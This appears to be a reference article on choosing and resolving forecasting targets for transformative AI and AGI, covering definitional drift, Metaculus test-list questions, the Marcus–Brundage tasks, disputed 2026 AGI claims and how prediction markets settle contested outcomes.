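# Choosing progress metrics that resist reinterpretation when forecasting transformative AI

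## What a forecasting target is and how its meaning can change

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give a date or a probability. A researcher may put the median date for human-level AI at 2040, or give a 10% chance that AI transforms the economy within twenty years. Governments, companies and research funders plan around such numbers. People can judge how accurate a forecast was only if they still agree on what it meant when the date comes. In AI they often don't, because the central terms have no settled meaning, researchers keep replacing the tests, and an achievement that seemed decisive beforehand can seem minor once a machine has managed it.

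A forecasting target is the event or quantity that a forecast is about. A reinterpretation is any change, after a forecast is made, in what people take the target to mean or how they measure it. Many reinterpretations are honest. For example, the makers of a test may correct errors in it. Even so, the forecast is then about something other than what the forecaster had in mind.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

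Scoring a forecast requires a target, a date, resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding the outcome) and a person or body to apply those rules. Their decision is called the resolution. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where users submit probabilities, write down all four requirements before a question opens.

If any of these is missing, the forecaster can explain away a wrong forecast. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) drew on years of competitions in which volunteers and experts predicted political and economic events. They point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. A forecaster whose prediction fails can also say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Setting a number and a date rules out most of these excuses.

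The competition that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gave an 80% chance of "AGI by the end of 2026" and another gave 30%. If the judge rules that AGI arrived, their scores are 0.04 and 0.49. If the judge rules that it did not, their scores are 0.64 and 0.09. The winner can therefore depend on how the judge interprets "AGI", even when the forecasts and the state of the world are the same.

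### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now named Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave this rough version and also a more detailed one, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

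- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later becomes widely credited as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

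Karnofsky conceded that the detailed version is "far from precise" and that neither version strictly implies the other. Some parts of the detailed version are harder to reinterpret than others. The description about jobs refers to the tasks of 2016, so new occupations cannot change its meaning, although somebody would still have to list those tasks. The description about scientists depends on what becomes "widely credited", which historians might take decades to decide.

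The arrival date is also ambiguous, because the rough definition has transformative AI "precipitate" the transition. Suppose that a model released in 2030 would transform the economy over fifteen years even if progress stopped there, and that a better model released in 2033 transforms it in two. Transformative AI arrived in 2030 on one reading and in 2033 on another, while anyone who waits to see the change itself will date it to 2035.

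Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress that it meant an extremely large change, larger than people may mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". Forecasters who accept this meaning still quantify it differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the US policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report that the term often stands for a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with human ones) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could meet Ord's definition while the economy grew only twice as fast as before, and a forecaster using the tenfold threshold would then say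 that transformative AI had not arrived.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is broadly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a less restrictive concept, since a system could transform the world through a few fields of science while lacking many human abilities. Beyond that broad sense, definitions of AGI differ so much that the term means little unless the writer says whose definition is meant. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a family of concepts. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which work qualifies or how much of it is "most". Dan Hendrycks and coauthors, whose scheme the RAND review also describes, compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory, and score GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. An article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu,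 *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), reports that the researcher François Chollet judges AGI by how efficiently a system learns, and the AI company Anthropic by how far AI speeds up research.

These differences mattered in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser also reported that Joscha Bach, one of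 the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. A forecast of "AGI by 2026" therefore came true well before 2026 by Agüera y Arcas's standard but failed by Bach's.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Much of the confusion is about which stage in a chain of events is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues divide the chain into three stages. Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when widely used products or workflows include that ability but its broad effects have yet to appear. The onset of societal transformation is when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

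Computer scientists tend to forecast capability, and economists tend to forecast economic change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord says that one common error in this field is using the same words to forecast very different things.

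Adding a fixed number of years to a forecast for one stage does not produce a forecast for another, because the gaps between stages vary. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might shorten the gaps further by helping with its own deployment. The definitions also don't match the stages exactly. Karnofsky's rough version of transformative AI belongs to the last stage, but a laboratory system with no customers could satisfy the description about jobs.

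Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues stress that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, reach very different conclusions about timing. But definitions do affect decisions. Participants in 2024 wargames made very different policy recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### Four kinds of reinterpretation

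A target can change its meaning in four ways, and recent events supply an example of each:

- People read the words differently. "AGI" used to stress the breadth of a system's abilities, and Musser found that many people now use it for intelligence beyond the human level.
- Somebody revises or replaces the measuring instrument. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% when the testers changed the software around the model.
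- Somebody edits the rules. According to Huxiu, a fixed term has replaced the clause in OpenAI's contract that the arrival of AGI would have triggered.
- The result stands, but people deny that it measured what mattered. After machines won at chess and Go, the field moved the boundary between human and machine intelligence so as to keep the two apart.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model and the same test, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. One was the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, and it works the same way for all companies' models. The other preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast of "above 90% on ARC-AGI-3" could resolve either way if it did not name a harness.

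Careful drafting partly protects against the first three kinds. The writer of a question can define the terms, name the version of the test and keep a dated copy of the rules. Drafting can do very little against denial, and the people who deny that a result mattered are sometimes right. ARC Prize itself cautions that saturation of its test (scores so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates models) should not count as proof of AGI. A forecaster who attaches such a caution to the target in advance limits what the target can show, but the same caution is hard to tell from an excuse when the forecaster adds it after losing.

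### The clairvoyance test and the faults of question writing

Decision analysts can check a question for loose wording with the clairvoyance test, which Ronald Howard set out in 1988. He imagined a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and instrument reading. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it means. Howard later added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgement, which rules out any question that leaves the clairvoyant to decide what counts as "intelligent" or "major".

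The Unjournal, a group that organises public evaluations of research, recommends the test in its guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions*. The question "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on the test, because even perfect knowledge of the future would not reveal how to tell one goal from another, or whether a goal came from the creators. The guide also reworks a question about whether advances in AI could lead to very bad outcomes, which its writer rated 3 out of 10 for precision. "Could" might mean a probability of 10%, or only that somebody can imagine such outcomes. The reworked question is about the risk that, before 2100, at least a tenth of humanity dies within some five-year period.

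People who write forecasting questions have learned to look for five faults. Invented questions about AI show how each one works.

A forecasting target is ambiguous when its wording allows more than one reading. "Will an AI run a large company by 2030?" could refer to an AI that holds the title of chief executive, one that makes most of the decisions, or one that drafts a strategy for a human to sign.

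Underspecification is a gap in the rules. For example, the wording of "Will an AI model beat the average candidate in the 2029 medical licensing examination?" is fairly plain, but the rules don't cover what happens if the examiners abolish the written paper that year or if the model passes only with access to the web.

A spurious resolution occurs when an event fits the wording of a question but not its purpose. For example, someone who wants to know how regulators will treat dangerous models might ask, "Will a government shut down a major AI data centre before 2029?" If a fire inspector closes such a data centre because of faulty sprinklers, the question resolves yes.

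A question has a trivial pathway when its outcome depends mostly on something other than what it is meant to measure. For example, "Will a developer report training a model with more than 10²⁸ FLOP before 2028?" is meant to measure the growth of computing power (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). If companies have stopped publishing such figures, the answer depends mostly on their disclosure policies.

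Badly set parameters make a threshold uninformative. The answer to "When will AI translate every living language as well as a native speaker?" depends on a few languages with very few speakers and almost no written text. A better threshold would cover only the hundred most widely spoken languages.

Ambiguous or underspecified questions fail the clairvoyance test, but questions with the other faults can pass, because the test checks only whether a question has an answer, not whether the answer is worth having. For example, a clairvoyant could answer the data-centre question at once, but the person who wrote it would learn nothing about regulators.

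### Precision against relevance

The Unjournal's rewritten question also loses something by no longer mentioning AI, which appears only in a follow-up about how the risk varies with spending on computing power for advanced AI. A judge in 2100 could settle the main question by counting deaths, but those deaths might be due to a pandemic or a war in which AI played no part.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described this general problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know about the stability of the eurozone or China's intentions, but these questions are too broad for a forecasting tournament. A tournament can resolve questions about a Spanish bond yield or whether two navies will clash by a certain date, but each answer would be only weak evidence about the broader question. Tetlock mentioned that critics compare this approach to a man looking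 for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

Tetlock's remedy was to ask many small questions around each large one. The forecaster estimates how likely each small outcome would be under each rival view of the large question. Suppose an AI indicator has a 60% chance of resolving yes if transformation is near and a 30% chance if it is not. A yes then doubles the odds that transformation is near, which raises an initial estimate of 20% to 33%. Four independent indicators of the same strength, all resolving yes, would raise it from 20% to 80%. But one strong new model can push up several AI indicators at once, so they are seldom independent and the true gain would be smaller. Margaret Levi, a political scientist at the seminar, objected that each event in such a cluster might have its own local cause, so that the events did not add up to a change in a country's conduct.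 Tetlock agreed that no conclusion necessarily follows, and claimed only that the cluster shifts the debate toward one side.

Precision can also bias a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction platforms have to turn "reaching AGI" into concrete criteria, and that doing so narrows the target. Narrow targets are easier to reach, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those of surveys that define AGI more broadly. A reader who takes a platform's median as the date of AGI in the broad sense will expect AGI too soon.

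Ord defends vague terms by comparing them to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers who climb into it find that the haze gradually thickens and later thins out, and at no moment can they say that they have just entered the cloud. The idea of being in the cloud is still useful, because it leads them to rope themselves together against the poor visibility and to pack cameras for the view from above. Ord grants that such concepts are much less useful close to the boundary, and thinks that the term AGI has already reached that point. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing models qualify as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar somewhat higher, accepts that this is debatable.

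There is a stronger case for deliberately choosing a vague target. People who ask when transformative AI will come often want to know the deadline for some work, such as making AI safe. If they instead use a precise target, such as the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, they also need to forecast how that year relates to the deadline. Ord's essay reproduces several experts' forecasts for this target. The precise target also draws attention to the last few jobs, which people may keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Those jobs can determine the forecast date even though they have no bearing on safety.

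The argument is sound for planning but weak for scoring forecasts. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. Two or three years of doubt about where the boundary lies would not change a plan based on a range that wide. But the same doubt can decide who wins a bet with a deadline of December 2027. Forecasters also choose their wording while the boundary is still far off, when vagueness does little harm, but the judge has to apply that wording near the boundary, where the concept is least useful.

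One compromise is to leave the wording loose but decide in advance who will interpret it. Tetlock credits Drazen Prelec of MIT with the idea of asking forecasters what a panel of experts will conclude on a set date, for instance whether Russia has become more aggressive over the past year. A panel could also judge whether AI has transformed the economy. A trusted panel can follow the purpose of the question and ignore cases like the faulty sprinklers. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the course of AI, and the experts' use of words can change before they rule.

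### Six questions for comparing targets

Targets for transformative AI range from lists of tests to national accounts, and no single scale ranks them. The six questions below are this reference's own and allow a rough comparison. Most of the answers are matters of degree.

1. Who publishes the number? It may be a statistical office, a research group or a company that sells AI. The publisher has to be still at work, and still interested, when the date comes.
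2. Is its unit fixed independently of AI? Hours and dollars would exist without AI. A percentage of tasks solved depends on which tasks somebody chose, often with the weaknesses of current models in view.
3. Can anyone revise past values? Statistical offices go on correcting growth figures for years, so a forecast of growth has to state which release counts.
4. Does it have a ceiling? A score cannot pass 100%, and a test on which every good model scores 98% has stopped measuring progress.
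5. Can those it measures move it? A developer can train a model for a particular test, or stop disclosing a figure. Sarma and colleagues make this point about thresholds set in training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model: they look easy to administer, but they invite gaming, and the figures are often company secrets.
6. How closely does it bear on transformation? If Y stands for reaching the target and E for the transformation itself, a good target has P(Y | E) close to 1 and P(Y | not E) close to 0. Models might reach the ceiling of a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) while daily life goes on much as before, which makes the second probability too high. AI might also transform society through abilities that the benchmark leaves out, and then the first is too low.

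## AGI questions built from lists of tests

A forecaster can avoid defining AGI by listing tests that an AGI ought to pass and asking when one system will pass them all. The best-known list of this kind dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the arrival of "weakly general" AI. The question, number 3479 on the platform, had about 1,700 forecasters by late 2025. Its resolution criteria require a single system that can do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

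- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In such a test, judges chat by text with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a program.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
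- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out four separate programs joined together. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game.

### Three items out of four

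On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four items as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the criteria require one system to meet all four items. A 2026 model could very probably pass all three language tests, but they would still have to be run on it.

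Each credit is also open to dispute. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, so whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether GPT-4.5 passed a test "of the type" that would have won it, and the criteria don't specify the length of the conversation or the number of judges. Ordinary chatbots are also easy to identify as machines, however capable they are. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, for example, the chatbot responds with a refusal that few human contestants would give. The item could therefore stay open only because no developer wants to build a chatbot that passes as human.

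The Winograd credit is the weakest of the three. The criteria ask for a robust version of the challenge and give Winogrande, a harder dataset, as an example. GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande in OpenAI's 2020 paper, well short of 90%, so it did not meet the criterion as written. Later models are much stronger and have probably been able to meet it for some time.

Blockchain.News describes the SAT requirement as "75% SAT performance", but the criteria refer to the 75th percentile, which is a rank among students. The error does little harm here, but it shows that a criterion can change when someone restates it.

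The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger's trial of an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, describes the Metaculus question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020. That year, GPT-3 showed broad ability with language, and the program Agent57 did the same with Atari games. The question stayed open because no unified system had learned *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours. The agent in the trial struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, so there was still a real gap in ability at the time.

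By September 2026, a language model had beaten a game that many players find far harder. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game with a vast number of interacting rules, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. In January, Kenny had expected that a person would need to build an elaborate harness first, but Astra wrote its own, and Kenny did not read the code.

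The win still doesn't meet the Atari item, because the Metaculus criteria allow only visual input. Astra played through a text terminal and could consult reference material, including the game's source code. Even if Astra cleared all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a judge would have to decide whether a model that read walkthroughs during training has learned the game from "just visual inputs", and whether a model and the helper programs it wrote for itself count as one unified system. The criteria date from 2020, when question writers had little reason to settle either point.

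### The SAT clause that disappeared

The SAT item used to require that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, presumably so that it would test mathematical reasoning and not memory. But developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, which almost certainly contain more than ten old exams, and they rarely disclose what is in them. In the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money, one trader guessed that every current model had been trained on SAT questions and doubted that any developer would leave them out "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Under that wording, nobody outside OpenAI could show that GPT-4 had met the item, and it very likely hadn't.

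Readers were still citing the clause in 2024, but a copy of the question from March 2026 does not contain it, so it was removed between those dates. The most likely reason is that the condition had become impossible to check.

The edit may have been sensible, but it changed what earlier forecasts were about. Suppose someone in 2021 gave a date in the 2040s because they thought no developer would bother to train a model without SAT papers. Their forecast now applies to an easier question, while someone who never noticed the clause benefits from the edit. Mollick's credit to GPT-4 is reasonable under the new wording but unproven under the old one. Readers can't tell from the published median how much difference the edit made, because the median pools forecasts entered under both wordings.

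### A harder list

Metaculus also hosts *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* (number 5121), which drops the word "weakly" and requires a single system to pass four harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. It must follow human-readable instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, using suitable robotic hardware. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and reach a set accuracy on programming problems at the first attempt.

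The criteria give the judge more freedom than those of question 3479. A single demonstration of the model-car task is enough, and a "sufficiently similar" one also counts, so the question can still be resolved if the manufacturer stops making the kit. Metaculus administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. The link to the assembly guides leads to an archived copy from January 2025, so somebody has edited this question too. That edit preserved the meaning of the target by keeping a reference available, whereas the deletion of the SAT clause made a target easier.

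Because of the robotic item alone, a system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would leave the question unresolved, even as it transformed much of the economy. The item is defensible, since some reasonable definitions of AGI include manual skill, but it makes the forecast partly about robotics.

### How the two medians moved

When the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, the median forecast on Metaculus question 3479 was 18 October 2025. In August 2025 the median was 19 April 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from January 2026 to June 2030. By late October 2025 the median had moved to 17 October 2027, so it had slipped by two years during a period of rapid progress. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports Mollick's remark in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out.

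Forecasts on question 5121 moved earlier instead. The median was June 2033 in late October 2025, April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and, in Metaculus' figures for 15 March, September 2032. This nine-month shift is weak evidence of a real change, because the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. The weaker question's move to a later date is harder to dismiss. Both questions were still open in March 2026.

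The most likely explanation is that the weaker question had stopped depending on general progress. Once three items were nearly settled, the date depended on whether anyone would run a language model through an old Atari game under the right conditions and whether Metaculus would accept the result. Better models help only a little with that. A reader who saw only the headline and the median might conclude that AI had slowed down.

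### Which question forecasters answer

The title of each question refers to a general AI system, and many people respond to the title rather than the criteria. In online discussions of these forecasts, some participants assume that regular Metaculus users read the criteria closely, while others suspect that many go by their own idea of AGI. One report misstated a Metaculus forecast as the claim that AI would be "better than humans at all relevant tasks" by 2042. The criteria did not require this, and when a reader objected, the writer replied that AGI had seemed to imply it.

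The substitution happened openly in the Manifold market on weak AGI. The market took its name and starting date from question 3479, but its creator promised to resolve it by the opinion of industry experts instead of the four tests. The creator expected AI to meet the standard by the end of 2025 but bet against it, doubting that the experts would recognise it. Another trader took the same position for different reasons, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" rule. A third objected that industry experts were biased, and compared asking them to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

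The factors that Metaculus users picked as relevant to question 5121 also hint that people had forgotten its criteria. In March 2026 the factors with the most votes were a war over Taiwan, with 84, and strong US regulation of AI companies, with 52. Both are reasons why AI in general might speed up or slow down, but they would affect the listed tests too, so the evidence is weak.

The two medians, however, moved in opposite directions. If everyone had been forecasting "AGI", progress should have moved both dates the same way, so at least some forecasters on question 3479 must have been thinking about the Atari item. The published median probably combines people who read the rules with people who didn't, in unknown proportions. Metaculus will score both groups by the rules when the question resolves.

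### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

A rival list came out of a bet. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks that AI might or might not manage by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately;
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
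- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- write books of Pulitzer Prize calibre with little or no human help;
- write screenplays of Oscar calibre in the same way;
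- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way;
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage treated success at eight or more of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, as AGI Society notes. This threshold removes one weakness of the Metaculus lists, since a system can fail two tasks and still qualify. But three of the tasks require a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning calibre, and a system must do at least one of them to reach eight. Very few people could do any of the three, whereas Metaculus chose the tests in question 3479 because an ordinary graduate could pass them.

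The word "calibre" also fails the clairvoyance test, because somebody has to judge it. A real Pulitzer would be easy to verify, but the prize committee might refuse to consider a machine's book, and a rule that required the award would then measure the committee's policy. The game task covers almost any new game, so it does not depend on a single title from 1984, though people could still disagree about what counts as "the basics".

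### September 2026: AGI without a test

These lists were all available when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang was firmer, declaring that "AGI has arrived." Neither man named a test. Huang also had a commercial interest, since Astra was trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come, as Revell (2026) noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

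The critics named different standards. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh took the claim to mean that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. By that standard, a single trivial failure refutes the claim. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, held OpenAI to its own charter, which concerns economically valuable work. A system might fail Walsh's test for years after passing Johnson's.

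Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to the ten tasks. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped develop the definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses the ten cognitive areas described earlier, and was now citing a harder list with several items that looked more like superintelligence.

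The charge is only partly fair. Marcus and Brundage had fixed their tasks the year before that definition appeared, so Marcus did not add a new requirement after seeing Astra. But he had endorsed two standards and could choose between them once the results were known. A list written in advance constrains its author much less if the author has also written another.

*A Definition of AGI* is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones such as induction and associative memory. A model's score is a percentage, so a model that fails at one thing loses points without failing the whole test. A forecaster still has to decide what score counts as AGI.

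AGI Society responded to the September claims by checking Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These included Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. They also included Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs people are paid to do. Astra did well on newer tests, with high scores on ARC-AGI-3 and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and nobody had run it on many of the older tests.

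For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. As with Mollick's count, the evidence comes from several systems, while the claim is about one. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. Even if the proof holds, Astra can be credited only with the formal checking, which resembles the last Marcus–Brundage task.

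### Why a list can fail in both directions

A question that requires every item on a list resolves only when the last one is met. If four items each have a 90% chance of being met by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four will be met by then is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With ten independent items at 80% each, the chance of passing all ten is about 11%, while the chance of passing at least eight is about 68%. In practice, better models tend to raise the chances for many items at once, which narrows the gap between passing most items and passing all of them. The remaining gap comes from items that don't improve with the others, either because they need different technology, like the model car, or because nobody has a reason to attempt them.

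The second cause is more awkward for forecasting. Question 3479 requires a system that people have "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the date depends both on when a model could pass the tests and on when somebody runs them under the stated conditions and publishes the result. Testing and publication depend on interest and money, and a developer with a powerful new model has little to gain from showing that it can navigate a video game from 1984.

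A question built from a list can also resolve yes without convincing anyone that AGI has arrived. Most of the Metaculus items are short tasks, and a system might pass them all yet be unable to complete a project that takes several weeks. Developers can train a system on specific narrow tasks far more easily than they can make it general, so a determined team might meet the criteria with a system that is good at little else. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would find it absurd to call the system that resolves question 5121 an AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is little more than evidence that some people have this doubt.

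The best defense of lists is that they set the criteria in advance. People can object to *Montezuma's Revenge* because Anthony wrote it down in 2020, and anyone who advocates a newer standard has to admit that it is newer. The September dispute had no criteria set in advance, so Huang, Walsh, Johnson and Marcus could each be right by their own standard, and further testing would not have settled the dispute.

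The reply is sound, but it depends on the text staying the same, and the SAT clause changed. To protect forecasters against hindsight, the platform hosting the list needs to keep a dated copy of the rules for every forecast and open a new question when it wants to change an old one. It also has to accept some embarrassing results, because dropping obsolete items when they become inconvenient means choosing the target after seeing the outcome.

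### The six questions applied to lists

| Question | Metaculus 3479 and 5121 | Marcus–Brundage tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the result? | Nobody does so regularly. A developer or volunteer must run the tests, and Metaculus rules on them. | Nobody does so regularly. Someone must judge each task. |
| Is the unit fixed independently of AI? | Partly. SAT ranks and model cars would exist without AI, but Winograd schemas are tests for machines. | Partly. Films and legal briefs would exist without AI, but "calibre" has no unit. |
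| Can anyone revise past values? | Yes. Metaculus can edit the criteria while forecasts stand. | The two bettors could agree to a change. |
| Is there a ceiling? | Yes. After a full pass the question tells nothing more. | Yes, at ten tasks, though a count of tasks shows partial progress. |
| Can those it measures move it? | Yes. Developers can train for the items or ignore them. | Yes, but broad tasks such as "almost any new video game" are harder to train for. |
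| How closely does it bear on transformation? | Loosely. The tasks are mostly short, and the robotic item could delay a yes until after a transformation. | More closely, mainly through scientific discovery and large programs. |

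## Who decides when an outcome is disputed

Nobody had the job of deciding whether AGI had arrived in September 2026, so the argument over GPT-6 Astra could not be settled. Forecasting platforms avoid this by giving someone the authority to decide how a question resolves. Written criteria rarely cover everything that happens, so that person's decision can determine which forecasters were right.

### Five ways to settle a question

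On Manifold, the person who creates a question also resolves it. The creator answers traders in the comments, then chooses yes, no, a percentage or N/A. A percentage splits the payout, so if a question resolves at 70%, a yes share pays 70% of its full value. N/A reverses every trade. Moderators can overturn a plainly wrong ruling, but otherwise traders depend on the creator's judgment. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, traders pressed the creator on what would count as agreement among industry experts. The creator admitted that the measure was vague and offered to apply common sense.

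Metaculus staff apply the criteria. A resolution council rules on ambiguous or contested cases, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*, which summarises the platform's guide for users. Metaculus can also resolve a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or as "annulled" when the question was faulty. Nobody receives a score in either case.

Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, leaves disputes to the holders of a digital token called UMA. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes the procedure:

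1. Anyone may propose an answer by putting down a bond.
2. If nobody objects within a short period, the answer becomes final.
3. An objector can post an equal bond to force a vote of token holders.
4. The majority receives the combined bonds and the minority loses its own.

Voters can also rule that a proposal came too early, or split the payout equally, so that yes and no shares each pay 50 cents. In the NASCAR case, proposers relied on the official leaderboard to name Denny Hamlin as the winner of a race. NASCAR confirmed the win at 8:26 p.m. and objectors filed their disputes a minute later, but the voters unanimously ruled that the proposals had come too early. One proposer lost about $30,000 despite naming the correct winner.

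Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, interprets its own contracts. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a contract on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, on which people traded more than $47.3 million. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly, dancing and mouthing lyrics. Kalshi decided that its rules did not settle whether this was a performance, and paid both sides at the last traded price.

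In a private bet with no named arbiter, the bettors have to agree on who won. If neither concedes, the only pressure on the loser to pay is the damage that refusing would do to their reputation.

### What annulment costs, and how often it happens

The treatment of an unclear case can matter as much as the ruling. Suppose that the price of a yes share has risen from 20 to 90 cents when a dispute breaks out, and that the judge finds no clear answer. The payout per share depends on the platform's remedy:

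| Remedy | Bought at 20 cents | Bought at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, as with N/A on Manifold (in play money) | 20 cents | 90 cents |
| Equal split, as on Polymarket | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Last traded price, as Kalshi paid for Cardi B | 90 cents | 90 cents |

A refund takes away the early buyer's whole gain, even if they judged the event correctly. An equal split costs the late buyer 40 cents. Metaculus forecasters have no money at stake, but when a question is annulled they lose credit for their work, perhaps after years of updating a forecast. Annulment may also distort their records. Disputes tend to arise when events take a form the question writer did not imagine, so the annulled questions are probably among the more surprising ones.

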